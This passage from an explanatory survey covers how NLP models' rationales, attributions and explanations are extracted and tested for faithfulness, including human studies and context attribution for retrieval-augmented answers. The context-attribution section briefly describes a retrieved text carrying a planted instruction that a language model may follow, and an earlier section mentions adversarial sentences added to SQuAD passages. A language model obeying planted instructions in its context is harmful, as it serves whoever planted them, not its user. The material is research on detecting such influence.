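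Selecting words from each sentence separately doesn't suit inference, because which words matter in the premise "a man playing an electric guitar" depends on whether the hypothesis is about the man or the instrument. The penalty for selecting scattered words is also a poor fit, because words that need to be compared, such as "guitar" in the premise and "banjo" in the hypothesis, can't be adjacent.

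### Selecting links between two sentences

In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) select links between words instead of the words themselves. They start from the decomposable attention model, which compares every premise word with every hypothesis word, and train it to set most of its attention weights to exactly zero.

Like the random choices in GMASK, keeping or dropping a link has no useful gradient. Lei and colleagues had dealt with this by sampling many selections and favouring the ones that worked, which is a noisy way to train. Bastings and colleagues instead draw each weight from a distribution they call HardKuma, which can produce exact zeros and ones but still allows training by gradients. For each pair of words, the network sets two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. The model then draws a random number $u$ between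 0 and 1 and calculates

$$k = \bigl(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\bigr)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r-l)k, \qquad h = \min\bigl(1,\max(0,t)\bigr).$$

The first step gives a number between 0 and 1. The second stretches that range, for example from $l = -0.1$ to $r = 1.1$, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give weights of 0, 0.575 and 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0. The probability of a zero weight has an exact formula, so Bastings and colleagues could train the model towards a chosen share of non-zero weights.

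The target on SNLI was to keep 10% of the links between words, and the model kept 8.5%. For a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8, that is about ten links out of 112. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%. The paper doesn't compare the remaining links with human highlights. A zero removes only the link between two words, so a word such as "banjo" could still affect the label by itself even when few links remain.

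Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, control the number of links more directly. Their model learns a cost $C_{ij}$ for linking unit $i$ of one text to unit $j$ of the other, then finds the cheapest way to match the texts:

$$\min_{P}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the strength of a link, and the strengths of each unit's links must add up to a fixed total. This is optimal transport, which was originally the problem of moving goods between two sets of places as cheaply as possible. For texts of $n$ and $m$ units, there is always an optimal solution with at most $n+m-1$ links.

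That is still too many to read easily, so Swanson and colleagues control the number of links by adding dummy units that can match anything at zero cost. Suppose linking "man" with "woman" costs 0.2, "guitar" with "banjo" 0.3, and the two wrong pairs 0.8 and 0.9. Without dummies, the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost keeps both correct pairs, for a total of 0.5. With one dummy in each text, "guitar" and "banjo" match the dummies instead, and only the link between "man" and "woman" remains.

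On e-SNLI, a version with exactly three links was 81.3% accurate, compared with 82.1% for an ordinary attention model. The attention model's accuracy fell to 76.3% when it could use only its weights above a small threshold. But the three-link version agreed poorly with human highlights. Its F1 score was 28.6 on the premise and 50.0 on the hypothesis, lower than the roughly 31 and 52 that marking every word would give.

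The model can also use information from words it didn't select. As with attention weights, the representation of "guitar" may already contain information about "man", even if no link includes "man".

### Selecting sentences from a passage

Selecting whole sentences avoids this problem if the model encodes each sentence separately or if the predictor reads only the selected ones. People also marked whole sentences as evidence for most of the question-answering data in ERASER, the benchmark from DeYoung and colleagues. ERASER puts seven datasets with human rationales into one format so that researchers can compare models' predictions and explanations. Five of the seven are inference or question-answering tasks with two separate texts.

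| Dataset | What the model compares | Average tokens per document | Agreement between people (token F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Premise and hypothesis | 16 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | Claim and Wikipedia text | 327 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | Question with a proposed answer, and a passage | 303 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no question and Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Evidence Inference | Question about a treatment's effect, and a report of a clinical trial | 4,761 | Not measured |

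The other two datasets are film reviews and multiple-choice questions about common sense. ERASER's version of FEVER leaves out claims without enough evidence. In MultiRC, the model labels each proposed answer true or false, and the evidence always spans more than one sentence. The agreement scores are rough, since FEVER's comes from only 24 documents.

Swanson and colleagues quote DeYoung and colleagues' results for a model of Lei and colleagues' type. On MultiRC, its rationales had an F1 score of 0.0 against the human ones, yet its F1 score on the task was 64.8. Training the selector on human rationales raised the rationale score to 45.6 but the task score only to 65.5. So the model did almost as well without the evidence people had marked, which is odd for a design that is supposed to decide from its evidence. Without such training, Swanson and colleagues' alignments with three links scored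 37.3 on rationales, compared with the other model's 0.0, and 62.0 on the task.

Joint training is difficult because the predictor can learn only from what the selector passes on, and the selector can learn only from how well the predictor does. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma and finds that it is worst for small models. To address this, it trains a small BERT to imitate both the rationales and the predictions of a larger select-then-predict model.

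Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, give the selector a target instead of a charge for each selected unit. They set the share of sentences $\pi$ that the model should usually keep, such as 20% for FEVER. If $\theta_j$ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence $j$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_m\bigl[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\bigr] + \beta\sum_j\left[\theta_j\log\frac{\theta_j}{\pi} + (1-\theta_j)\log\frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi}\right].$$

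The first term is the predictor's error on the sentences that the sampled mask $m$ keeps. The second is a penalty that grows as the selector's probabilities move away from the target $\pi$. With $\pi = 0.2$, a sentence kept with a probability of 0.2 adds no penalty, one that is never kept adds 0.22, and one kept with a probability of 0.9 adds 1.15. Training therefore favors a probability far from 0.2 only when it reduces the predictor's error enough to offset the penalty. The model never masks the question or claim, because Paranjape and colleagues assume that the predictor needs it.

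The table gives weighted F1 scores on the task. For the model in the last column, human rationales replaced the selector in both training and testing.

| Dataset | Full text | Selected sentences | Selected, with human rationales for 25% of training examples | Human rationales only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |

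The scores fall because the selector picks the wrong sentences. Reading less text is not the cause, since the human rationales alone give better results than the full text. When the selector was trained without human rationales, its token F1 against them was 42.7 on FEVER, 24.9 on MultiRC and 12.8 on BoolQ. With human rationales for a quarter of the training examples, F1 rose to 63.9, 54.0 and 19.2.

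Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, do without a separate selector. Their model receives the question or claim with one sentence at a time, and once with no sentence at all. Each time it predicts a label, and the highest label score serves as its confidence $c_i$. The final answer is the most confident prediction, and the sentence behind it is the rationale. If $\ell_i$ is the error of the prediction from sentence $i$, training minimises

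$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident prediction. Suppose two sentences have errors of 0.1 and 1.2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of 0.32, and the reverse gives 0.98, so the model learns to be confident about sentences that help.

This design's accuracy on FEVER was 90.1%, compared with 90.2% for an ordinary BERT. Its sentence-level rationale F1 was 79.7, which rose to 91.9 with training on human rationales. For the astronaut question, one sentence is enough to answer "no", but answering "yes" would take two, and a model that reads sentences one at a time can't combine them.

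The design's near match with BERT on MultiRC (66.8% compared with 67.7%) is therefore suspicious, because every question there is supposed to need several sentences. Glockner and colleagues tested three copies of their model and found that an ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 93.3 on the examples all three got right (nearly half the test set) and 11.8 on those none got right. BERT apparently succeeds mostly where one sentence is enough, for example because that sentence shares words with the proposed answer.

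Selecting a sentence is also a limited way to explain why a model rejects an answer. The selected sentence was part of the human evidence 79% of the time when the model correctly accepted an answer, but only 36% of the time when it correctly rejected one. A model can reject an answer because nothing in the passage supports it, and no single sentence shows that support is missing.

### Judging the hypothesis phrase by phrase

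For inference, *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) divides the decision across phrases of the hypothesis instead of choosing a rationale. For example, given the premise "the man in the black wetsuit is walking out of the water" and a hypothesis that adds that he is "carrying a surfboard", the system splits the hypothesis at its noun phrases into "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". It also joins neighbouring phrases into longer ones. BERT judges each phrase against the whole premise, with the rest of the hypothesis hidden.

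The label then follows from a fixed rule. If any phrase contradicts the premise, the pair is a contradiction. If none does but at least one is neutral, the pair is neutral. Otherwise it is an entailment. Here only "carrying a surfboard" is neutral, so the whole pair is neutral.

SNLI has no labels for phrases, so the training works backwards from the rule. If $\tilde{a}_{i}$ is the model's score, from 0 to 1, that phrase $i$ is neutral, part of the objective is

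$$\bigl(\max_i \tilde{a}_{i} - y\bigr)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a neutral pair and 0 for an entailment. A neutral pair then needs at least one phrase with a high score, and an entailment needs every score to be low. Contradictions get a similar term of their own. They don't train the neutral scores, because a contradictory hypothesis may or may not contain neutral phrases as well.

BERT was 90.33% accurate on SNLI with this method and 90.77% without it. Earlier systems that combined logic with neural networks had reached between 81.2% and 87.8%. Stacey and colleagues checked the model's labels for phrases by taking those that contained everything a person had highlighted in the hypothesis and comparing the model's label for each with the correct label for the sentence pair. The labels matched in 84.75% of cases, and in 88.29% after training on the highlights.

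The method also helped when data was scarce. After training on 1,000 SNLI examples with highlights, the model scored 54.8% on one MultiNLI test set and 57.1% on another, compared with 48.5% and 49.2% for ordinary BERT. The method didn't help on HANS, a dataset with pairs such as "the doctor was paid by the actor" and "the doctor paid the actor", where word order matters.

If the hypothesis is "a woman playing banjo", this model can mark both "a woman" and "playing banjo" as contradicting the premise, which is more than many annotators marked. But the explanation covers only the hypothesis, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that each phrase judgement is as opaque as any other neural network's. The model could label "playing banjo" a contradiction without using the premise's "guitar". In one case, the premise mentioned a girl and "another person", and the model treated "a man" as a contradiction.

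### Are these models faithful by construction?

DeYoung and colleagues describe models that pass only selected text to the predictor as faithful by construction, and *Learn from A Rationalist* still says the design guarantees faithfulness. The design does guarantee that the predictor receives only the selected text, but the selector processes the full text and may already have made the decision.

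The single-pixel code that Jethani and colleagues found in L2X is one example. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives a simple version for text, in which a selector could work out the sentiment of a review, then pass on the first word if it is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor would only have to count the words. It would use nothing but the rationale, yet a reader couldn't learn from those words why the review was classified as positive or negative.

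Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether real models leave such signals. They trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without any of the words. They tested the models of Lei and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues, whose model is called FRESH. FRESH takes its rationales from the importance scores of an ordinary trained model, then trains an independent predictor on those rationales.

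| Dataset | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | Training failed | 54.2% |
| AGNews, news topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | Training failed | 38.9% |

The positions clearly carry information about the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the predictors use this information, and some of it may not come from a leak, for example if people put praise and complaints in different parts of a review. Evidence Inference is the only task here with two texts, and its results are close to chance. The test shows that leaks are possible in practice, but it is weak evidence that they are common in inference or question answering.

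A selector can also mislead without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one that decides from one part of the text, then passes on another part chosen to lead the predictor to the same answer. An inference selector might predict contradiction from "banjo" alone but select both "guitar" and "banjo", because that pair reliably leads the predictor to contradiction, even though the selector's own prediction did not use the premise.

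Even if the selector leaves the answer to the predictor, the rationale doesn't show how the predictor used the selected words. The both-words, additive and either-word models could each be the predictor, and the rationale would be "guitar" and "banjo" for all three. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that developers want to know whether a model used the wrong words or got the wrong answer from the right ones. A rationale can't show which of these happened if the selector has already determined the answer.

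If the question or claim stays visible, a model can also use it to decide, rather than relying only on the text it selects. Glockner and colleagues' model could answer from a FEVER claim alone but rarely did. However, its F1 score fell from about 90 on the normal test set to 65.1 on one designed so that clues in the claim don't help. The model had probably been relying partly on the claim even when it selected a sentence as the explanation.

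### Attempts to close the gap

One remedy adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out, and trains the selector to make that network fail. As *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) explains, this pushes the selector to include all the relevant words in the rationale. A selector that signalled contradiction by picking only "the" would now be penalized for leaving out "guitar" and "banjo". The selector could still decide on a label first and choose the words afterwards. In a related design that *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes, the selector does this explicitly, predicting the label and then using it to choose the rationale.

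FRESH trains the two networks separately, so they can't develop a code together. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, FRESH's positions revealed less than those of the jointly trained models on both film-review datasets and on news topics. They still revealed something, and a predictor can learn to use any pattern in them. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X targets the code more directly by training the predictor on random selections.

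*Hide&Seek* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training objective. For what it calls switch features, such as "both" in the astronaut question, the selection that minimises the usual joint objective differs from the one that minimises the error the objective is meant to approximate. More data or longer training wouldn't fix this mismatch.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order in a design called predict-select-verify. The model first classifies the full text, then a selector looks for words that support the decision, and the model checks that those words alone lead to the same prediction. *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes this as adding words to the rationale until the prediction matches. Accuracy can't fall, because the full text determines the label and the rationale is offered only as evidence for a decision already made. But the model no longer decides only from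 the selected words. The problem with sufficient subsets also returns, because "banjo" may be enough to reproduce a prediction that also used "guitar".

The designs of Glockner and colleagues and of Stacey and colleagues offer a different protection. No part of them reads the whole input before choosing, so no selector can hide the answer in its choice. The model gives each FEVER sentence a label and a confidence without seeing the other sentences, which can affect the result only by scoring higher. However, the model can't connect sentences, such as one that names a person and another that refers to them as "she", or two biographies that together answer a question.

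## Which explanations best predict what the model will do?

If an explanation correctly shows what a model relied on, a reader should be able to use it to predict how the model's answer will change when the input changes. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test this only on inputs damaged by removing words. Ye and colleagues edited HotpotQA and SQuAD examples so that they still read like ordinary text, then compared how well different explanation methods predicted the model's answers.

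### Predicting answers to edited inputs

Ye and colleagues start with a hypothesis about how the model handles an example, such as "the model compares the two astronauts' nationalities". They test the hypothesis by running the model on edited versions of the example. They then try to predict whether the hypothesis holds using only the explanation of the original example.

To make the prediction, they add up the importance of the words that the edits change. Let $P$ be these words, such as "French" and "German" in the astronaut question. For methods that score single words and methods that score pairs, the totals are

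$$f = \sum_{i \in P} s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = \sum_{i \in P \text{ or } j \in P} s_{ij}.$$

If $f$ is above a threshold, the prediction is that at least one edit will change the answer. Suppose "French" scores 0.30, "German" scores 0.15 and the threshold is 0.40. Then $f$ is 0.45, which is above the threshold, so the answer should change. If the model answers "no" to every version, the prediction was wrong.

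Ye and colleagues applied this to 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, with four versions of each. The correct answer differed between versions, but a RoBERTa model changed its answer for only 52% of the questions.

Another 50 examples were bridge questions, where the model must identify one thing to find another. One asks what government position a woman held and identifies her in a clause. The strongest link in the layer-wise attention attribution was between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador", which suggests that the model ignored the clause. When Ye and colleagues added a sentence about Hillary Clinton serving as secretary of state, the model gave that position instead. They wrote two such misleading sentences for each question, which changed the model's answer to 56% of the questions. To predict which answers would change, they divided the importance of the main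 part of the question by the importance of the whole question.

The SQuAD test used 276 questions with several versions of Jia and Liang's attack, which adds an answer-like sentence to the passage. The model was predicted to resist the attacks if the names and numbers in the question had high scores. In "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50", the names and numbers are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50".

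The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Method | Features scored | Yes/no questions | Bridge questions | SQuAD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | None | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | None | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | Words | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | Words | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | Words | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | Words | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
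| Archipelago | Pairs | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution | Pairs | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Layer-wise attention attribution did best in all three settings, but its lead over single-word methods was large only on the yes/no questions, where it got 42 of 50 predictions right, compared with 36 for LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. On bridge questions, it beat SHAP by one example.

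All the accuracies are probably too high, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to work best on the same examples they used to measure its accuracy. The results for the model's confidence suggest that the effect can be large. On yes/no questions, confidence had an AUC of 49.8, where AUC is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen question whose answer changed scores higher than one whose answer didn't. That is about chance, but with the best threshold, confidence was right 64% of the time, 12 points more than always predicting the most common outcome.

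Layer-wise attention attribution also had the highest AUC, a measure that needs no threshold, on yes/no questions, with 87.9 compared with 75.2 for integrated gradients. That difference was statistically significant despite the small sample. On bridge questions, the method's AUC lead over SHAP and integrated gradients was not statistically significant.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pair scores suit question answering better than word scores. But on yes/no questions, the other two pairwise methods did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The formula for $f$ also adds up the scores of every pair that includes "French", which produces a single-word score. A method therefore gets no credit for finding that the model compared "French" with "Germany". The advantage on yes/no questions probably comes more from the layer-wise calculation than from scoring pairs.

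The procedure also works only when someone can choose a hypothesis and identify the words to edit. Ye and colleagues looked through 61 yes/no questions to find their 50. They skipped questions such as whether two places in China are coastal, because the answer was not explicit in the passage.

### Words, pairs or phrases

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs. It used BERT and the encoder-decoder model BART on the SNLI and FEVER datasets.

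The single-token explanations used Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. The corresponding methods for token pairs were bivariate Shapley, attention weights and layer-wise attention attribution. The Louvain algorithm then grouped each set of pair scores into phrases. Two models, two datasets and three methods give 12 comparisons.

A phrase pair contains more words than a token pair, so removing it would usually have a larger effect. To make the comparison fair, Sun and colleagues counted the different tokens in the top phrase pairs and gave the other explanations the same number. For example, "playing an electric guitar" and "playing banjo" contain six tokens, so the single-token explanation gets its six highest-scoring tokens, and the token-pair explanation gets enough of its top pairs to cover six.

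Comprehensiveness measures how often the predicted label changed when the highlighted tokens were masked, and sufficiency measures how often it changed when everything else was masked. Simulatability measures how much better a second model predicted the first model's labels, by F1 score, when it was trained on inputs with the explanation marked than when it was trained without explanations. The table shows how many of the 12 comparisons each type of explanation won.

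| Test | Single tokens | Token pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with human marks, word by word | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The last row follows the scores that Sun and colleagues list, although their text credits phrases with nine wins.

Phrases did worst on comprehensiveness, probably because they include words such as "an" that use up the token allowance without affecting the prediction. They scored best most often on sufficiency, but on FEVER neither phrases nor pairs reliably beat random selections. Single tokens beat random selections in every comparison on both measures, so they are the safest choice if faithfulness matters most.

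Layer-wise attention attribution, the best method in Ye and colleagues' test, usually did worse than random on comprehensiveness here. The two tests used different tasks and models, but a method can apparently predict the effect of realistic edits well and still do badly when words are masked.

The number of wins overstates the results for human agreement. Phrases scored below randomly chosen phrases in 5 of the 12 comparisons, and single tokens scored below random tokens in 10. For FEVER, the human annotations came from SpanEx, whose annotators marked phrases, which may favour phrase explanations. Explanations also matched the words people marked better than the links people drew between them. For BERT on SNLI, the best phrase explanations scored 78.3 for words and 57.4 for links.

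On simulatability, phrases improved the second model's F1 score by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 3.1 for single tokens and 3.0 for token pairs. The results depend on how the explanation is presented. Sun and colleagues put brackets and rank numbers around the highlighted words. When they instead listed the highlights after the text, phrases did best in only two of the six comparisons for BERT, but in all six for BART.

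This test is also easier than Ye and colleagues' test. The second model predicts the label of the same input that the explanation describes, so it doesn't have to predict the effect of changing "guitar" to "banjo". It can also learn any pattern in the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg had found that the positions of selected words can partly reveal a model's decision, and the second model could use those positions without learning why the decision was made.

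### How people read highlights

Unlike a trained simulator, people can't read the scores exactly. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words shaded as if to show their importance to a sentiment model. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated its importance to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any consistent influence on the ratings other than the shade itself came from how people read the shading. They fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings to separate these influences and allow for differences between workers.

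Shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other factors distorted them. Ratings increased with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences got higher ratings, as did words with strongly positive or negative meanings. Ratings also rose during the experiment. One worker gave a 3 to a full stop that the display had coloured red, explaining that there seemed to be no reason it would matter.

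In a second study, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences from a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences again affected the ratings, as did capital letters and a word's grammatical role. In a third study, the shades came from integrated gradients, and word length still affected the ratings.

Bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colours reduced the drift over time. But in all three studies people saw one sentence at a time, so the results don't show how readers interpret a link between two texts. The effect of word length suggests people may overrate a highlighted phrase because it covers a larger area. The effect of positive and negative words suggests someone reading about the guitar pair may overrate "banjo" because it is their own reason for calling the pair a contradiction.

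### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) tested whether explanations help people judge if a question-answering system's answer is right. Over 500 participants used a system that finds its own evidence. They read or heard a paragraph of evidence, a single sentence of evidence, or a human-written summary. The explanations helped them decide when to trust an answer, but the extracted evidence and the summaries often misled them into accepting wrong answers.

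Later studies suggest that people do better with source text than with an AI's argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw passages retrieved by a search tool were faster than those who had only the full document, and about as accurate. Those who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they trusted the explanation too much and made more mistakes, especially with long answers.

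*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways for an AI assistant to help people check facts in cases where the AI had low confidence in its judgement. Showing people only the evidence and search results was the one form of help that raised their accuracy when the AI was right, from 61.5% to 79.3%, without lowering it when the AI was wrong.

Written explanations don't always cause over-reliance. The fact-checking explanations in *Show me the evidence* (2026) quoted the relevant evidence and described how it contributed to the AI's verdict or its certainty. People who saw them followed wrong advice no more often than people who saw no explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this study, participants generally regarded the evidence itself as the most reliable source. But an explanation that quotes evidence selectively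 could still be very persuasive.

In these studies, however, the evidence was text relevant to the answer and not necessarily text that the model had relied on. A passage can help someone spot a mistake even if the model ignored it. The results therefore provide good reason to show people source text, but little evidence about whether attributions help.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tests highlights more closely, though in decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, while highlighting parts of the text made no significant difference. Even so, people made more mistakes with a wrong suggestion in any form than with no suggestion.

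In *QED* (2020), participants judged whether an answer was right using highlights that link phrases in a question to matching phrases in a passage. But people had made the links by hand to imitate a hypothetical model, so the study tested how useful ideal links are. Links extracted from a real model may be less useful.

### Putting attributions into words

Attributions can also be turned into sentences, which makes them easier to compare with a model's own explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds of explanation on three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,204 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

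For the attributions, Hong and Roth used MExGen to find the most important sentence and word in the passage. They inserted these into fixed templates, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as one fluent sentence. The models also wrote two kinds of explanation: a short justification after the answer and step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge predicted the answer exactly, averaged over the three models.

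| Explanation | Increase in correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten | 2.1 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.5 |
| Sentence and word, in a template | 8.6 |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 21.5 |

These results seem to favour sentences over words and step-by-step reasoning over attributions. But the prompts that Hong and Roth provide for the judge include the questions without the passage. An explanation that quotes a sentence therefore also gives the judge text that may answer the second question. Explanations that quote a single word rarely do this, which could explain why they didn't help.

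Hong and Roth's comparison with random sentences partly addresses this problem. For Llama-3, a random sentence from the passage raised the judge's accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most important one, so the choice of sentence matters. However, the sentence that contains the first answer may also be more useful than a random one for answering a related question, even if it contains no information about the model. The benefit also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 judging, the most important sentence raised accuracy for Llama-3 by only 3.9 points.

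Step-by-step reasoning also gives the judge information about the passage. In one example, the judge could predict that the model would decline to give a founding date for the Office of Eastern Medicine, because the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. To find out how much of the benefit was specific to the model, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama-3's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama-3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage or the task.

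In another test, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with or without its explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. Template explanations had helped the judge, but they didn't reliably help the small model. This makes it more likely that the reasoning contains some useful information about the models' behaviour. The evidence for attributions is weaker, and repeating the experiment with a judge that always sees the passage would be much more informative.

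### Text explanations guided by highlights

Highlights can also guide a model as it writes an explanation. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called G-Tex. A model first learns to predict labels, and its attention weights provide highlights made of single tokens, token pairs or phrase pairs. A second model then learns to use these highlights to produce both the label and a written explanation.

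The second model receives the highlights as a graph that links the highlighted tokens. An extra layer updates each token's representation $h_v$ with the average representation of the tokens linked to it:

$$h'_v = \sigma\left(W\left[h_v \oplus \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\right]\right).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of linked tokens, $\oplus$ joins two lists of numbers, $W$ contains learned weights and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. If the highlights link "guitar" with "banjo", each word's representation will include information about the other when the model writes its explanation.

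To test faithfulness, Yuan and colleagues inserted random adjectives before nouns, making 16 altered versions of each input. If an adjective changed the label, the new explanation should include it. They counted an example as unfaithful if at least one such explanation left the adjective out. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI examples with changed labels that were unfaithful, for BART and for T5, another model with an encoder and a text generator.

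| Highlights used | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 57.7 |
| Single tokens | 33.8 | 44.7 |
| Token pairs | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| Phrase pairs | 33.3 | 45.2 |

All three kinds of highlight helped. Yuan and colleagues argue that pairs and phrases are more useful than single tokens when a task involves two texts, but the differences in the table are smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

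They also used ComVE, where the model identifies which of two statements contradicts common sense. With T5 and single-token highlights, the share of all examples that were unfaithful fell from 69.0% to 57.5%, mostly because labels changed less often. Among examples whose label changed, 90.5% were unfaithful, compared with 92.4% without highlights. With pairs or phrases, the share of all examples that were unfaithful rose to more than 76%.

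An explanation can also pass this test by mentioning the adjective while being wrong about why it mattered. On a set of multiple-choice questions, every version of BART, with or without highlights, scored 100% for faithfulness, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. A more basic problem is that the highlights come from the first model, while the second makes the final prediction. If the second model relies on different words, the highlights will guide it towards the wrong explanation.

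*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a related method, CLUE, which does not require training a second model. CLUE uses links between phrases to steer a language model as it explains why it is uncertain, for example because two pieces of evidence conflict. Human evaluators generally found these explanations more helpful and less repetitive, but such ratings measure how useful an explanation seems, not how well it predicts the model's behaviour.

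## How are a language model's answers traced to the documents it was given?

When a language model answers a question from ten retrieved documents, a user may want to know which of them the answer came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this problem context attribution in *ContextCite*. A context attribution method scores each piece of the context by how much it contributed to the generated text. The pieces are usually sentences, but can also be words, paragraphs or whole documents. The question normally stays fixed.

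The explained output is the log-probability of the answer. To explain one statement in a longer answer, the method uses the log-probability of that statement, given everything the model wrote before it:

$$\log p(r_i,\dots,r_j \mid C, q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

Here $C$ is the context, $q$ is the question, and the statement runs from token $i$ to token $j$ of the answer $r$. The answer stays fixed when the context changes, so the model doesn't have to generate a new one, and a single run gives the probability of every token in the answer.

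### Supporting sources and causal sources

A passage can be the source of a statement in two senses, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative and contributive. A corroborative source supports the statement. Anyone can check this without access to the model, by taking the passage as premise and the statement as hypothesis. A contributive source caused the model to write the statement, and only a test on the model can establish that.

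A source can cause a statement without supporting it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the false statement, but nothing in the context supports the statement.

A source can support a statement without causing the model to make it, often because the model had already learned the fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a page of software documentation that correctly describes a function. A model that learned about the function in training may give the same answer without the page, in which case the page gets a low attribution score.

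A supporting passage can also be unnecessary because another part of the context leads the model to the same answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One text gives the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output the same date. Only the first supports the answer, but the model may have followed the second. Leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to pieces of context, can give both texts a low score because either one is enough to produce the answer.

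Checking whether the sentences that caused a model's statement also support it can help catch errors. If they don't, the statement is probably wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sentences that had contributed most to each of its answers and asked it whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones much better than giving the model the whole context again.

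### Removing sentences at random

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, finds causal sources in four steps:

1. Choose a random set of sentences to delete, giving each sentence a 50% chance of staying.
2. Run the model on the shortened context and record the probability $p$ of the original answer.
3. Convert $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
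4. After a number of such runs, fit a linear model to the log-odds and use its weights as the scores.

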